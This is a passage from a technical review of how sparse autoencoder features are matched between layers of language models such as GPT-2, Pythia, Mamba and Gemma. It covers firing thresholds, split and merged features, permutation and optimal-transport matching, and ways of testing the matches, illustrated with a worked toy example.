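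The number of firings can also mislead because text is repetitive. A feature for a rare surname may fire 30 times in one article and nowhere else. Those firings are much weaker evidence than 30 firings in different documents, so it helps to count documents as well as tokens.

A baseline shows how high the best score gets by chance. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compared individual neurons across five GPT-2 models on 100 million tokens. It took each neuron's best correlation with a neuron in the other model and subtracted its best correlation with a randomly rotated version of that model's neurons. The difference was above 0.5 for only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) used the same baseline with 5 million tokens.

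For SAE features, a good baseline is to shift all the downstream activations by several thousand tokens and search for the best partners again. Each feature keeps its firing rate and its bursts of activity, but the shift breaks the link between the layers, so any score that often appears after it is too low to count as a match. A rotation is probably too easy a baseline to beat, because it would mix thousands of sparse activations into dense ones.

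### Deciding when a feature is active

Jaccard similarity, sufficiency and necessity all depend on what counts as firing. Balcells and colleagues rejected a single fixed cut-off because the maximum activations of GPT-2 features vary widely, so a value that one feature regularly exceeds may be higher than another ever reaches. They set each feature's cut-off at 20% of its maximum activation instead. This adapts to each feature, but a single token with an unusually high activation can distort it. If a feature usually fires at 6 but once reaches 50, its cut-off is 10, and nearly all its normal firings count as inactive.

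The maximum also has to be known before counting starts, and it can only rise as more text comes in. Balcells and colleagues measured it on 17.5 million tokens. The cut-off leaves fewer usable firings, perhaps 30 of the 100 in the earlier example, so the token budget should be based on firings above the cut-off.

With BatchTopK SAEs, co-firing counts also depend on how the tokens are grouped, because whether a feature fires on a token depends on the other tokens in the batch. *MetaSAEs* (2026) removes this dependence by fitting a fixed threshold for each feature on 5 million tokens, so that the feature fires about as often as it does under BatchTopK.

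### Pythia and Mamba on Wikipedia

In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (September 2026), Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues matched SAE features from the middle layers of Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M. They ran 10 million tokens of English Wikipedia through both models and counted any activation above zero as firing. For each of the 12,288 Mamba features, they kept the Pythia feature with the highest Jaccard similarity. They processed the Pythia features in blocks of 512 to stay within 24 GB of GPU memory.

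The best scores ranged from 0.234 to 0.411. Nagaraj and colleagues classed scores above 0.35 as aligned, which covered 99.98% of the Mamba features, and concluded that the two models learn nearly the same features. But they chose this threshold after seeing the range of scores, acknowledge that it only describes the data, and didn't measure a random baseline. Two features that fire equally often and have a Jaccard similarity of 0.35 share only about half of their firings, which is a weak match by most standards.

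The narrow range is also strange, because Wang and colleagues found best correlations between similar models ranging from below 0.2 to above 0.95. One possible cause is a Pythia feature that fires on almost every token. Its Jaccard similarity with any other feature would be roughly the other feature's firing rate. If most Mamba features fired on 35% to 41% of tokens, this one Pythia feature would produce nearly all the reported scores. But a Mamba SAE with those firing rates would hardly be sparse, so this may not be the explanation. Checking the firing rates and counting how many Mamba features share the same partner would show whether it is.

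The Pythia dictionary is also almost three times as wide as the Mamba one, which gives each Mamba feature more chances of a high-scoring match. Nagaraj and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study.

### Dependence on the text

A feature for Python code will rarely fire on Wikipedia, so activations there can't show which feature it matches. All three Mamba features outside the aligned group responded to formatting, including "External links" headings, slashes in web addresses and timestamps in tables. Different text would probably have produced different exceptions.

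Limited text can also make different features look identical. Suppose an upstream feature fires on every closing bracket, while a downstream feature fires only on closing brackets in citations. In a sample where brackets appear only in citations, both fire on the same tokens and their Jaccard similarity is 1. Matching features separately on two kinds of text, such as web pages and code, and comparing the matches would help find such cases.

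Special tokens and punctuation also cause false matches. Lan and colleagues found many pairs whose features responded most strongly to padding, spaces, line breaks or punctuation. Removing these pairs raised the similarity scores considerably. They also required the two features in a pair to share at least one of their five strongest tokens, and removed cases where several features had the same partner. Only about 10% to 30% of the pairs remained. The filtered set was cleaner for comparing models, but removing features that share a partner would be a mistake when looking for features that merge between layers.

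### Firing together without a link

More text doesn't help rule out matches between features that fire together without a causal link. A feature for French text and a feature for accented letters will often fire on the same tokens, although neither depends on the other, and a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of how often they do.

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives some evidence that activations follow the underlying computation only loosely. It uses one SAE for an MLP's input and another for its output, and calculates for each token how much a small change in an input feature would change an output feature. On a sample of 10,000 tokens from Pythia-70M, the correlations between this number and the two features' activations were weaker than expected, mostly about 0.1. The sample was small, and the test covers an MLP, where nothing carries a feature forward unchanged.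 In a residual stream, strong co-firing is more likely to mean that the same feature is present at both layers.

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) is more optimistic about co-firing. It compares links found by intervening on features in models of cell biology with links found from co-firing, scored by pointwise mutual information (how much more often two features fire together than chance predicts). Between 91% and 95% of the downstream features were the same in both sets, which the paper takes as confirmation that co-firing tracks real information flow. However, the two sets had no upstream features in common, so no pair of features could appear in both. The overlap therefore doesn't test whether co-firing picks the right upstream partner. Testing that requires intervening on the matched pairs themselves, as Balcells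 and colleagues did with ablations.

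## Features that split, merge or have no partner

When a feature passes through a layer unchanged, the matching methods usually find the same partner for it. Their results differ when a feature splits into narrower ones, merges with others, or has no counterpart in the other dictionary. A toy example, small enough to work out by hand, shows how they differ.

### A toy layer

This example uses a residual stream with three dimensions and a dictionary of three features on each side of one layer. Features A1, A2 and A3 are upstream, and B1, B2 and B3 are downstream. All decoder columns have length 1, and every feature has an activation of 1 when it fires. The text is 20 tokens long.

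| Feature | Decoder column | Fires on tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1–4 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 0) | 5–10 |
| A3 | (0, 0, 1) | 11–12 |
| B1 | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 1–4 |
| B2 | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 5–8 |
| B3 | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 9–10 |

A1 continues into the next layer as B1, with its direction slightly rotated. A2 splits into B2 and B3, as a feature for the word "evidence" might split into one for its courtroom sense and one for its scientific sense. A3 has no partner, because no downstream feature fires on tokens 11 and 12. A perfect method would match A1 to B1, match A2 to both B2 and B3, and leave A3 unmatched.

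These are the cosines between the decoder columns:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| A3 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.80 |

The methods give these partners:

| Method | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward top-1 | B1 | B2 | B2 |
| Backward top-1 | B1 | B2 and B3 | None |
| Mutual best partners | B1 | B2 | None |
| Permutation | B1 | B3 | B2 |
| Permutation with folding | B1 | B2 | B3 |
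| Correlation of at least 0.95 | B1 | None | None |
| Necessity of at least 0.999 | B1 | B2 and B3 | None |

The forward search wrongly shows A2 and A3 merging, and it misses B3. The backward search is correct, but only because this layer creates no new feature. If the B features are upstream instead, B2 and B3 merge into A2, and A3 is new. The forward search then finds the merger, but the backward search wrongly matches A3 to B2 as its ancestor.

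Mutual matching keeps a pair only if each feature is the other's best partner. Both pairs it keeps are correct, but it leaves B3 unmatched, so B3 looks like a new feature when it is really one branch of A2. Mutual matching is therefore good for collecting reliable pairs but poor for counting new features.

A feature's best candidate can be a false match even when there is a large gap between its score and the second-best score. Cao and colleagues prove that a nearest-neighbour match survives sampling noise if this gap is more than twice the largest error in any score. More data would then not change the choice of partner, but that partner may still be a bad match. In the toy cosines the gap is 0.2 for A2 and 0.6 for A3, so A3's match looks safer even though it is false.

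### What one vanished feature does to a permutation

A permutation has to give A3 a partner, and this changes the partner of A2. The pairing A1–B1, A2–B2, A3–B3 has a cosine total of 0.96 + 0.80 − 0.80 = 0.96. If A2 and A3 swap partners, the total is 0.96 + 0.60 + 0.60 = 2.16. The solver therefore returns the swapped pairing, which loses the good pair A2–B2 but avoids pairing A3 with B3, a feature that points in roughly the opposite direction.

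Suppose features 1, 2 and 3 have thresholds of 2, 4 and 1 at both layers. Folding multiplies each cosine by the two features' thresholds, so A2–B2 now contributes 4 × 4 × 0.8 = 12.8. The first pairing totals 3.84 + 12.8 − 0.8 = 15.84, and the swapped pairing totals 3.84 + 2.4 + 2.4 = 8.64. Folding therefore restores the A2–B2 match, but it also matches A3 with B3, whose cosine is −0.8.

Sorting matches by error doesn't identify the false one. After folding, the squared distance is 0.32 for A1–B1, 3.6 for A3–B3 and 6.4 for A2–B2. The false match, A3–B3, has a smaller error than the correct match A2–B2 because A2 and B2 have longer columns.

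Applying a cosine cut-off after solving doesn't help the unfolded permutation either, because its two wrong pairs both have a cosine of 0.6 and pass a cut-off of 0.5. Applying the cut-off before solving works better. This means subtracting 0.5 from every cosine, replacing negative results with zero, solving, and treating any pair that scores zero as unmatched. The first pairing then totals 0.46 + 0.30 + 0 = 0.76 and the swapped one 0.46 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.66, so the solver matches A2 to B2 and leaves A3 without a partner. In this example, any cut-off below 0.4 brings back the wrong pairing. No cut-off recovers the whole split, because a one-to-one rule can match A2 to B2 or B3 but not both.

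The same limit affects one-to-one matching on activations. With the toy correlations, it would pair A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, whose correlation is −0.11. *Features have life history. And we should care* uses a cut-off of 0.5 when matching features between training checkpoints, and the same cut-off would remove the false pair here. The paper follows each feature as a chain of accepted matches from when it first appears, so when a feature splits, one branch continues the chain and the other counts as new.

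### A correlation cut-off and what it does to splits

Firing scores handle A3 well, since it never fires together with any downstream feature. They differ over A2:

| Pair | Pearson | Jaccard | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 and B2 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| A2 and B3 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |

Matching by necessity finds both branches, but Pearson correlation drops as the parent's tokens are split among branches. If a downstream feature fires only where its parent does, on a fraction p of the parent's tokens, and both fire rarely and at constant strength, their correlation is about √p. The toy values are slightly lower because the features fire on a large share of only 20 tokens. An even two-way split gives 0.71 for each branch, and an even three-way split gives 0.58. To reach 0.95, a branch must keep about 90% (0.95²) of the parent's tokens.

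Balcells and colleagues used 0.95 for GPT-2 small, so under their rule nearly every real split counts as one feature that disappears and several that appear. They arrived at the number by a binary search:

1. Start at a correlation of 0.5 and collect feature pairs that score close to it.
2. Show the experimenter random pairs from this set, with the descriptions that GPT-3.5 wrote for the two features.
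3. The experimenter decides whether the two features seem to mean the same thing.
4. Move the cut-off up or down depending on the answer, and repeat until the range is narrow.

A binary search for the cut-off tries 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.94, so it gets close to 0.95 within about five steps. One wrong judgement early on sends it permanently into the wrong half of the range. The descriptions are also unreliable. One pair has a correlation of 0.99, but GPT-3.5 described the upstream feature as being about padding or cushioning and the downstream one as being about objects with flat surfaces. The upstream feature actually detects the words "pad" and "pads". Mistakes like this make equivalent features look different, which pushes the cut-off up.

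The procedure also tests whether two features are equivalent, which is stricter than testing whether one comes from the other. In one example from Balcells and colleagues, a feature for long number sequences has a correlation of 0.82 with a feature for phone numbers at the next layer. If the descriptions are right, the downstream feature is a specialised version of the upstream one. The procedure treats them as unrelated because their correlation is below the 0.95 cut-off.

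### How many features appear and disappear

Under this cut-off, more than half of the features at each layer of GPT-2 small appear or disappear, and the share rises to 80% in the later layers. Balcells and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may build up features for later use, and that the model then drops them from the residual stream.

The cut-off could produce much of this pattern. Wang and colleagues found an average best correlation of 0.81 between two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model, so two dictionaries for one layer would appear to lose many of each other's features at a cut-off of 0.95. Best correlations also fell with depth in their study, which would add to the apparent turnover in later layers. Repeating the count on two SAEs from the same layer, at several depths, would show how much of the apparent turnover occurs without any change of layer.

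Laptev and colleagues conclude that fewer new features form in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B, whereas the GPT-2 counts show the most turnover there. They took 250 texts from each of four datasets, picked five tokens in each text, and checked which of a residual stream feature's closest decoder matches were active on the same token. From about layer 16, a growing share of features had an active match only in the previous residual stream. After layer 18, the share with an active match only in the MLP output fell.

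The two studies use different models, and their tests differ even more. Balcells and colleagues require nearly identical activations across 10 million tokens, while Laptev and colleagues require only that the closest match be active at the same moment. A late-layer feature that becomes slightly narrower passes the second test but fails the first. Both results could therefore be correct if late layers refine existing features more often than they create new ones.

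Many features in the Gemma experiment had no active match. Every residual stream feature has a closest decoder match in each of the three dictionaries, but on many tokens none of the three was active. Laptev and colleagues call this group "From nowhere", and it was the largest of their eight groups. They suggest that some features may fire sporadically, or that the matching may be wrong. A feature formed from several upstream features could also end up in this group, because the search checks only one candidate per dictionary.

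Match counts based on decoder columns can be lower still. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained a TopK SAE with 4,608 features at each of 18 layers of Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. At any layer, 2–3% of the features had a match at the next one. Of the layer 0 features, 114 had a match at layer 1, 67 at layer 4 and 10 at layer 8.

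Kendiukhov concludes that features are overwhelmingly specific to their layer and that the model rebuilds its biological content at every step. However, undertrained SAEs could explain a large part of the low match rate, since each one learned from 1 million token positions. In Gemma 2 2B, Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on 5 million tokens shared only 2% of their features with a reference SAE at the same layer, though the figures aren't directly comparable because those SAEs were of a different type and were trained on a different kind of model. Kendiukhov also reports "information highways" between layers, with figures from 63% to 99.8%, which suggests that a feature without a decoder match can still be connected to the next layer.

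### Cosine cut-offs

Cut-offs for decoder directions vary with the comparison. Studies of different seeds often use 0.7, while Laptev and colleagues use 0.5 between neighbouring residual streams. For matches in the MLP output, they used 0.15 for steering and 0.25 for the particle physics chain. The 0.4 cut-off used by Balcells and colleagues applies to necessity, so it isn't comparable with any of these.

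In the toy layer, a cosine cut-off cannot distinguish a parent and its branch (A2 and B3) from an unrelated pair (A3 and B2). Both pairs have a cosine of 0.6, so any cut-off accepts both or rejects both. The firing data do distinguish them, because A2 and B3 fire together twice and A3 and B2 never do.

A researcher can use a loose cosine cut-off to collect candidate pairs, then check them on a short run of text. Keeping five candidates for each of 16,384 features leaves about 82,000 pairs to check instead of 268 million, which makes it practical to run enough tokens to measure rare features. The candidate list should include the best partners from both the forward and backward searches, because a split or a merger shows up clearly in only one of them.

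### AND, OR and one-way implication

Necessity and sufficiency can also link one downstream feature to several upstream ones. Balcells and colleagues looked for downstream features with exactly two upstream neighbours that scored at least 0.999. They interpreted the downstream feature as an approximate AND gate if both neighbours had high necessity, and as an approximate OR gate if both had high sufficiency.

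| Score | Upstream features | Downstream feature |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity (AND) | References to animals, specifically sheep; the word "Lamb" next to a specific suffix | Mentions of lamb |
| Necessity (AND) | Redesigning or altering something; construction and refurbishment | Renovation of buildings or sites |
| Sufficiency (OR) | Organisations with "Life" in their name; MetLife Stadium and Half-Life | The term "Life" |
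| Sufficiency (OR) | Internet browsers; web browsing | Web browsers |

These scores support only one of the two conditions for each AND gate. A necessity of 0.999 for both upstream features means that when the downstream feature fires, both upstream features almost always fire too. An AND gate must also fire whenever both upstream features do. Suppose the sheep feature and the "Lamb" feature fire together on 500 tokens, and the downstream feature fires on 50 of those and nowhere else. Both necessities would be 1, but the downstream feature would be off on 90% of the tokens where an AND gate would fire.

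The OR case fails in the opposite way. High sufficiency means the downstream feature fires whenever either upstream feature does, but it may also fire for other reasons. If the "Life" feature fires on 1,000 tokens and the two upstream features fire on 100 each, it fires on at least 800 tokens where neither upstream feature does.

Two further ratios complete the test, where u₁ and u₂ are the upstream features and d is the downstream one:

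$$\text{AND:}\;\; \frac{n(u_1, u_2, d)}{n(u_1, u_2)} \approx 1, \qquad \text{OR:}\;\; \frac{n(u_1, d) + n(u_2, d) - n(u_1, u_2, d)}{n(d)} \approx 1$$

n is the number of tokens on which all the listed features fire. The first ratio is the share of joint upstream firings on which the downstream feature also fires. The second is the share of downstream firings on which at least one upstream feature fires. Both ratios need the count n(u₁, u₂, d), which a table of pairwise scores doesn't contain. Getting it from a second pass over the text takes little compute for a short list of candidates.

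Pairwise scores can still rule out an OR gate. If the two upstream features' necessities add up to less than 1, the downstream feature sometimes fires when neither of them does, so it can't be an OR of the two. If they add up to 1 or more, an OR gate remains possible.

Testing the 0.999 requirement also takes a lot of data. If a downstream feature fires 100 times and the upstream feature fires every time, the measured necessity is 1, but the true exception rate could be about 3%. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 firings without an exception. In 10 million tokens, only features that fire on at least one token in 3,300 reach that number, and a firing counts only if it exceeds 20% of the feature's maximum activation.

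Balcells and colleagues liken the patterns to gates and warn that errors add up as the number of neighbours grows. If five upstream features each have a necessity of 0.95, all five are guaranteed to be active together on only 75% of the downstream feature's firings. They also compared groups by hand, without a quantitative measure, and judged those found with necessity and sufficiency easier to interpret than those found with Pearson and Jaccard scores. In one Jaccard group, a feature for political party names and one for events, possibly including the word "party", both led to a feature for the Communist Party.

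We can also use the second ratio to test a split by swapping the layers. In the toy example, B2 and B3 together fire on all six of A2's tokens, so they account for all of A2. If they fired on only four, part of A2 would have disappeared or gone to a feature the search missed.

### Checking the reconstruction error

A feature with no partner may have disappeared from the model, or the downstream SAE may simply have failed to learn it. In the second case the feature's direction should still be in the residual stream, inside the part that the SAE can't reconstruct. Balcells and colleagues looked for it there:

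1. Run 10 million tokens through the model and find the tokens on which an upstream feature reaches at least 10% of its maximum activation.
2. At the next layer, subtract the SAE's reconstruction from the true state. The difference is the error ε.
3. Take the dot product of ε with the upstream feature's decoder column u.
4. Plot this value against the upstream feature's activation.

If a feature survived into the next layer but that layer's SAE missed it, the dot product would rise with the activation. The researchers saw no evidence of this and conclude that the disappearing features no longer exist downstream, possibly because they split or merged.

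The check rules out one explanation, but it doesn't show that the direction is gone. The state at the next layer is h = ĥ + ε, so

$$h \cdot u = \hat{h} \cdot u + \varepsilon \cdot u$$

When the last term is close to zero, the reconstruction contains as much of the direction u as the true state does. That amount may be zero, or it may be all of it. Suppose the stream carries 10 × A2 = (0, 10, 0) through a layer unchanged, and the downstream SAE has only B2 and B3 to represent it. With activations of 8 and 6, they reconstruct it exactly:

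$$8 \times (0,\, 0.8,\, 0.6) + 6 \times (0,\, 0.6,\, -0.8) = (0,\, 10,\, 0)$$

The error is zero and A2's direction is fully present, but no single downstream feature represents it. Plotting h · u against the activation as well would distinguish this case from removal of the feature, because h · u stays high here but falls to zero if the layer has removed the feature.

The plots also cover a different group of features from the counts of 50% to 80%. In the plots, a feature had "disappeared" if its necessity was below 0.4 with every feature in the next layer. This definition excludes features that split into narrower branches, since their necessity with each branch is close to 1, but includes features that merge into a much broader one. For example, an upstream feature that fires on 100 tokens and always triggers a downstream feature that fires on 1,000 has a necessity of 0.1 and a sufficiency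 of 1. The result is therefore weak evidence about most of the features that fail the correlation cut-off. A stricter definition would require both necessity and sufficiency to be low.

### Filtering pairs by their error

Balagansky and colleagues deal with unmatched features by applying their permutation only to the pairs with the smallest weight errors. They choose a quantile q and divide the upstream features into those with an error below it, whose activations form z⁻, and those above it, whose activations form z⁺. With the permutation written out, the prediction of the next state becomes:

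$$\hat{h}^{(t+1)} = W_{dec}^{(t)}\, z^{+} + W_{dec}^{(t+1)} P^{\top} z^{-} + b_{dec}^{(t+1)}$$

The method decodes features that have a low matching error with their downstream partner's decoder column, and the others with their own. At quantile q = 1, this is ordinary SAE Match. At q = 0, it uses no matches and gives the upstream SAE's reconstruction with the downstream bias. Balagansky and colleagues tested a range of quantiles and gave detailed results for layers 3, 10 and 20. Lower errors generally went with higher explained variance, though the results varied little among pairs with large errors.

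They take this as evidence that the weight error reflects similarity in meaning. We would expect the same result if prediction were best when it hardly used the matches, since a low quantile leaves most features with their own columns. Keeping the permutation for the same number of random pairs would show how much the error ranking contributes.

The formula also assumes that a feature without a partner passes through the layer unchanged, which conflicts with what Balcells and colleagues concluded from the reconstruction errors. Dropping the z⁺ term would treat unmatched features as lost instead. Comparing the two versions on the same pairs would be a simple test of what happens to unmatched features, at least those that fire strongly enough to affect the result.

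A quantile filter can't count unmatched features. With q = 0.8 it rejects a fifth of the pairs at every layer, however good or bad the matches are. It can also reject the wrong pairs, because the errors depend on the length of the folded columns. In the toy layer with folded weights, a filter that retains two of the three pairs keeps A1–B1 and A3–B3 and drops A2–B2. On tokens 11 and 12 the prediction writes A3's activation along B3, which points almost opposite to A3. Ranking the pairs by cosine would have kept the two good ones.

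### Dividing a feature among several partners

A partial or soft assignment lets a feature belong to several partners in different proportions. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) does this with optimal transport, a method for moving a set of weights from one place to another as efficiently as possible, and uses the resulting transport plan as the matching. Earlier work by Cao and colleagues uses optimal transport only to measure the distance between the contexts of two features, then matches each feature to its nearest neighbour.

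Every feature first gets a weight equal to its mean squared activation, or energy, divided by the total for its dictionary. Call these weights a_j for the first dictionary and b_k for the second. The cost of a pair depends on how far the two activations rise and fall together:

$$c_{jk} = 2\left(1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[x_j y_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[x_j^2]\, \mathbb{E}[y_k^2]}}\right)$$

The cost is 0 for features whose activations are proportional and 2 for features that never fire together. The plan P is a table of non-negative numbers in which row j adds up to a_j and column k adds up to b_k. The method chooses the table that minimizes the total cost plus a small penalty, which spreads the weight out and makes the solution unique. The fraction of feature j that goes to feature k is P_jk / a_j.

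Without the penalty, the toy layer has this plan:

| | B1 (weight 0.40) | B2 (weight 0.40) | B3 (weight 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (weight 0.33) | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 (weight 0.50) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| A3 (weight 0.17) | 0.07 | 0 | 0.10 |

The plan shows A2's split by moving 80% of its weight to B2 and 20% to B3. It also has to move A3's weight somewhere, but all of that weight travels at the maximum cost of 2, compared with an average cost of 0.46 for A2. To show this difference, Suvorikova and colleagues score each feature by the fraction of its weight that goes to partners below a chosen cost. With a limit of 1, the score is 100% for A1 and A2 and 0% for A3.

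The proportions are slightly off. B2 and B3 actually take 67% and 33% of A2's tokens, but A3 has taken up half of B3's weight, so A2 sends more to B2. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the plan gives the exact shares when it contains only a parent and its branches, but note that in a full dictionary all the features compete for the same weight.

They also analyse absorption, in which two dictionaries both have a general and a specific feature, but the second switches the general feature off wherever the specific one is active. For example, its feature for European countries might stay off on "Estonia" because its Estonia feature now also represents being a European country. In their idealised model, the first dictionary's general feature sends the absorbed share of its energy to the second dictionary's specific feature and the rest to its own counterpart. If the first dictionary's country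 feature has 20% of its energy on "Estonia", the plan sends 80% to the second dictionary's country feature and 20% to its Estonia feature. A top-1 search would return the country feature as a normal match and miss the change.

The weights are essential for splitting features. Suvorikova and colleagues point out that an earlier soft-matching method, which gives every unit the same weight, is a special case of theirs. When two dictionaries have the same width and every feature has the same weight, some one-to-one assignment always reaches the lowest possible cost, so without the penalty, splitting a feature cannot lower the cost.

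The choice of cost matters as much. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two features can have identical decoder columns and never fire together, or perpendicular columns and always fire together, even in SAEs that reconstruct their input exactly. If the toy plan uses decoder cosines for its costs, it sends all of A3's weight to B2 at a cost of 0.8. This is close to A2's average cost of 0.70, so A3 does not stand out as a feature without a partner.

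The method also gives confidence intervals for the fractions. It treats each document as one sample, which helps with features that fire many times in one article, and it accounts for errors in the weights and costs together. The intervals are valid only for features or groups chosen in advance or on separate text, so a researcher can't pick the most striking split in the plan and report its interval from the same data.

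Suvorikova and colleagues developed the method for SAEs trained at the same place in a model from different starting weights. The activation cost could also be computed between adjacent layers, because it needs only the activations of both dictionaries on the same tokens, and dividing each energy by its dictionary's total removes the overall growth of the residual stream. It is not yet known how well the plan works across layers. A full plan for two GPT-2 small dictionaries would have 604 million entries, so it would probably be practical to start with the features that the simpler searches leave unmatched or match several times.

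## Testing the matches and comparing the methods

Nobody knows the true partner of each feature in a real language model, so researchers test a matching method against evidence the method didn't use. The easiest check is whether features with similar decoder columns also fire together. A harder test is to predict the next layer's state from the matches, and the most demanding is to remove a feature and see what happens to its supposed partner.

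### Whether decoder partners fire together

Laptev and colleagues checked whether cosine similarity reflects shared firing. If it does, features whose MLP match is active should tend to have higher MLP cosines than those whose match is off. The team used the same 5,000 tokens as in their study of where features in Gemma 2 2B originate, with 1,250 each from general web pages, simple short stories, mathematical writing and Python code. They had sorted the active features into eight groups by which of a feature's three closest decoder matches were also active, and they compared the cosines of these groups.

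They used the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the scores of two groups together and measures whether one group tends to rank higher. They ran it for every pair of groups in each layer and dataset and counted how often the p-value fell below 0.001. For example, they compared features with an active match only in the MLP output to features with active matches in both the MLP and attention outputs. The attention cosines of the two groups differed significantly in 100% of the tests, as expected. But the previous-residual cosines also differed in 67% of the tests and the MLP cosines in 72%, even though the two groups don't differ in whether those matches are active.

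At roughly 75 active features per token, 1,250 tokens from one dataset give more than 90,000 firings at each layer, so even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The firings also aren't independent, because a feature's cosine comes from the weights. A feature that fires on 50 of the tokens can contribute the same cosine 50 times.

Laptev and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity is a good proxy for correlated activation. Their tests show that the two are related, but not how closely. A more useful test would measure how often partners with a cosine of, say, 0.6 fire together, compared with random partners that have the same firing rates.

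When the analysis was repeated on Llama Scope, the groups were slightly harder to tell apart by their cosines. Active attention matches were also much more common than in Gemma, so the Gemma counts probably understate the role of attention.

Balcells and colleagues view decoder cosine less favourably, based on their work on GPT-2 small, but they describe only early results and give no figures. They object that the residual stream's layout may drift and that the measure ignores the text passing through the model. They suggest that combining it with activation measures might work better than using either alone.

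In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask report the opposite for SAEs trained on a single layer. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304 features, and found that decoder cosine similarity correlated highly with a measure of how much two features fire on the same tokens. They claim this only for similar features.

They also tested what a high cosine means for reconstruction. They added each feature of the 1,536-feature SAE to the 768-feature SAE, one at a time, and measured whether the reconstruction error rose or fell:

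| Highest cosine with a feature of the small SAE | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or below | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 281 | 598 |

Adding a feature to the small SAE lowers the reconstruction error if the feature was missing, but raises it if the SAE already captures that information, because the information is then counted twice. A low cosine was a reliable sign that a feature was missing, since 96% of low-cosine features improved the reconstruction. A high cosine was a weaker sign of a duplicate, because 32% of the features above 0.7 also improved it.

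Several differences between the studies could explain why their results differ. Two SAEs at one layer read the same vector, so features with the same direction receive nearly the same input and differ mainly in their thresholds and neighbours. Between layers, attention and the MLP change the vector. Matching may also work better in Gemma than in GPT-2 small, because neighbouring layers are more alike in larger models and chance cosines are lower in a 2,304-dimensional stream. The shared random seed that Paulo and Belrose report for Gemma Scope could also raise the cosines.

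The standards of success also differ. Laptev and colleagues count a partner as firing if it is active at all on the token, while Balcells and colleagues looked for features with the same meaning. Judging cosine over all 600 million pairs for two layers would give a result that depends mostly on unrelated pairs, where a cosine of 0.05 or 0.1 is uninformative.

GPT-2 small is probably not the main problem. Cao and colleagues found that matches by decoder cosine between its layers 5 and 6 did almost as well as their context-based matches when a language model compared the descriptions. Balcells and colleagues used an algorithm to group features whose activations were strongly linked, without using decoder directions. In the example groups they show, features from the same layer had decoder cosines of at least 0.75. The most likely explanation is that cosine works well for finding a feature's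 closest partner but poorly for scoring arbitrary pairs.

### Predicting layer 15 from layer 14

In an appendix, Laptev and colleagues compared the methods by how well they predict one layer's state from the previous one. They followed the same encode, match and decode steps as Balagansky and colleagues, using the Gemma 2 2B residual stream after layers 14 and 15, but allowed other matrices T in place of the permutation. With one row in T per upstream feature and one column per downstream feature, the predicted activation of downstream feature j is

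$$\hat{z}_j = \sum_i T_{ij}\, z_i$$

A top-1 cosine search can match several upstream features to the same downstream feature. The corresponding column of T then contains several 1s, and the activations of those upstream features add up. The top-1 map gave the highest explained variance of the maps compared, including every permutation.

The cost of a forced partner may explain this. Suppose an upstream feature with unit decoder column u and activation z passes through the layer unchanged, and its partner has the unit column v. Ignoring all other features, the squared error of the prediction is

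$$\lVert z u - z v \rVert^2 = 2 z^2 \left( 1 - \cos(u, v) \right)$$

With z = 10, a partner at a cosine of 0.8 leaves an error of 40, and a partner at 0.1 leaves 180. Leaving the feature out gives an error of 100, so any partner with a cosine below 0.5 gives a larger error than no partner. A top-1 search can match two features to the same good partner, while a permutation has to match one of them to a different column, often with a much lower cosine.

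Laptev and colleagues also tried keeping the largest scores as weights instead of replacing them with 1. A folded map with the two largest scores for each feature beat the permutation, but the plain top-1 map did best. This is slightly surprising, because multiplying the activation by the cosine gives a smaller error for a single feature (36 instead of 40 in the example). The top-1 map may do better because weights below 1 shrink every activation, while the vectors in the residual stream tend to grow with depth. The experiment covers one pair of layers, and its results mostly reflect features that fire often and strongly.

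### Whether folding helps

The same appendix weakens the original case for parameter folding. Balagansky and colleagues introduced folding to improve the matching and reported that it did. Laptev and colleagues found that folding helps when activations are carried from one layer to the next, because it adjusts their scale, but that it has almost no effect on which permutation the solver finds unless the matching includes the encoder biases. Balagansky and Gavrilov co-wrote both papers, so the group is revising its own earlier claim.

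The exception may reconcile the two results, because the original experiments matched on all the weights, including the encoder biases. A bias is in the same units as a threshold, and the product of two biases has no upper limit, but the inner product of two unit decoder columns can't exceed 1. If two features each have a bias of −6 and a threshold of 6, then without folding, the biases add 36 to the pair's score and the decoder columns add at most 1, so the solver pairs features largely by the size of their biases. With folding, the biases add 1 and the decoder columns add up to 36.

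If this explanation is right, folding improved the original matches mainly by keeping the biases from outweighing the directions, and leaving out the biases would have helped about as much. Neither paper tests this directly.

The original paper does have one result that favours folding and doesn't depend on the scale of the activations. Folded matches had a higher matching score, meaning paired features were more likely to be active at both layers.

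There is little reason to fold the weights before decoder-only matching. Rescaling is still useful when moving an activation to the next layer. Laptev and colleagues use folding in their steering experiments, where the thresholds indicate how strongly each feature usually fires.

### Switching off the upstream partner

If an upstream feature is really the source of a downstream one, removing it should weaken the downstream feature or turn it off. Laptev and colleagues tested this at layers 6, 12 and 18 of Gemma 2 2B:

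1. Take 35 web texts and pick five random tokens from each.
2. At each token and layer, sample up to 25 active residual stream features, skipping those with no active match.
3. Subtract the matched feature's contribution (its activation times its decoder column) from the previous residual stream, the MLP output or the attention output, at that token only.
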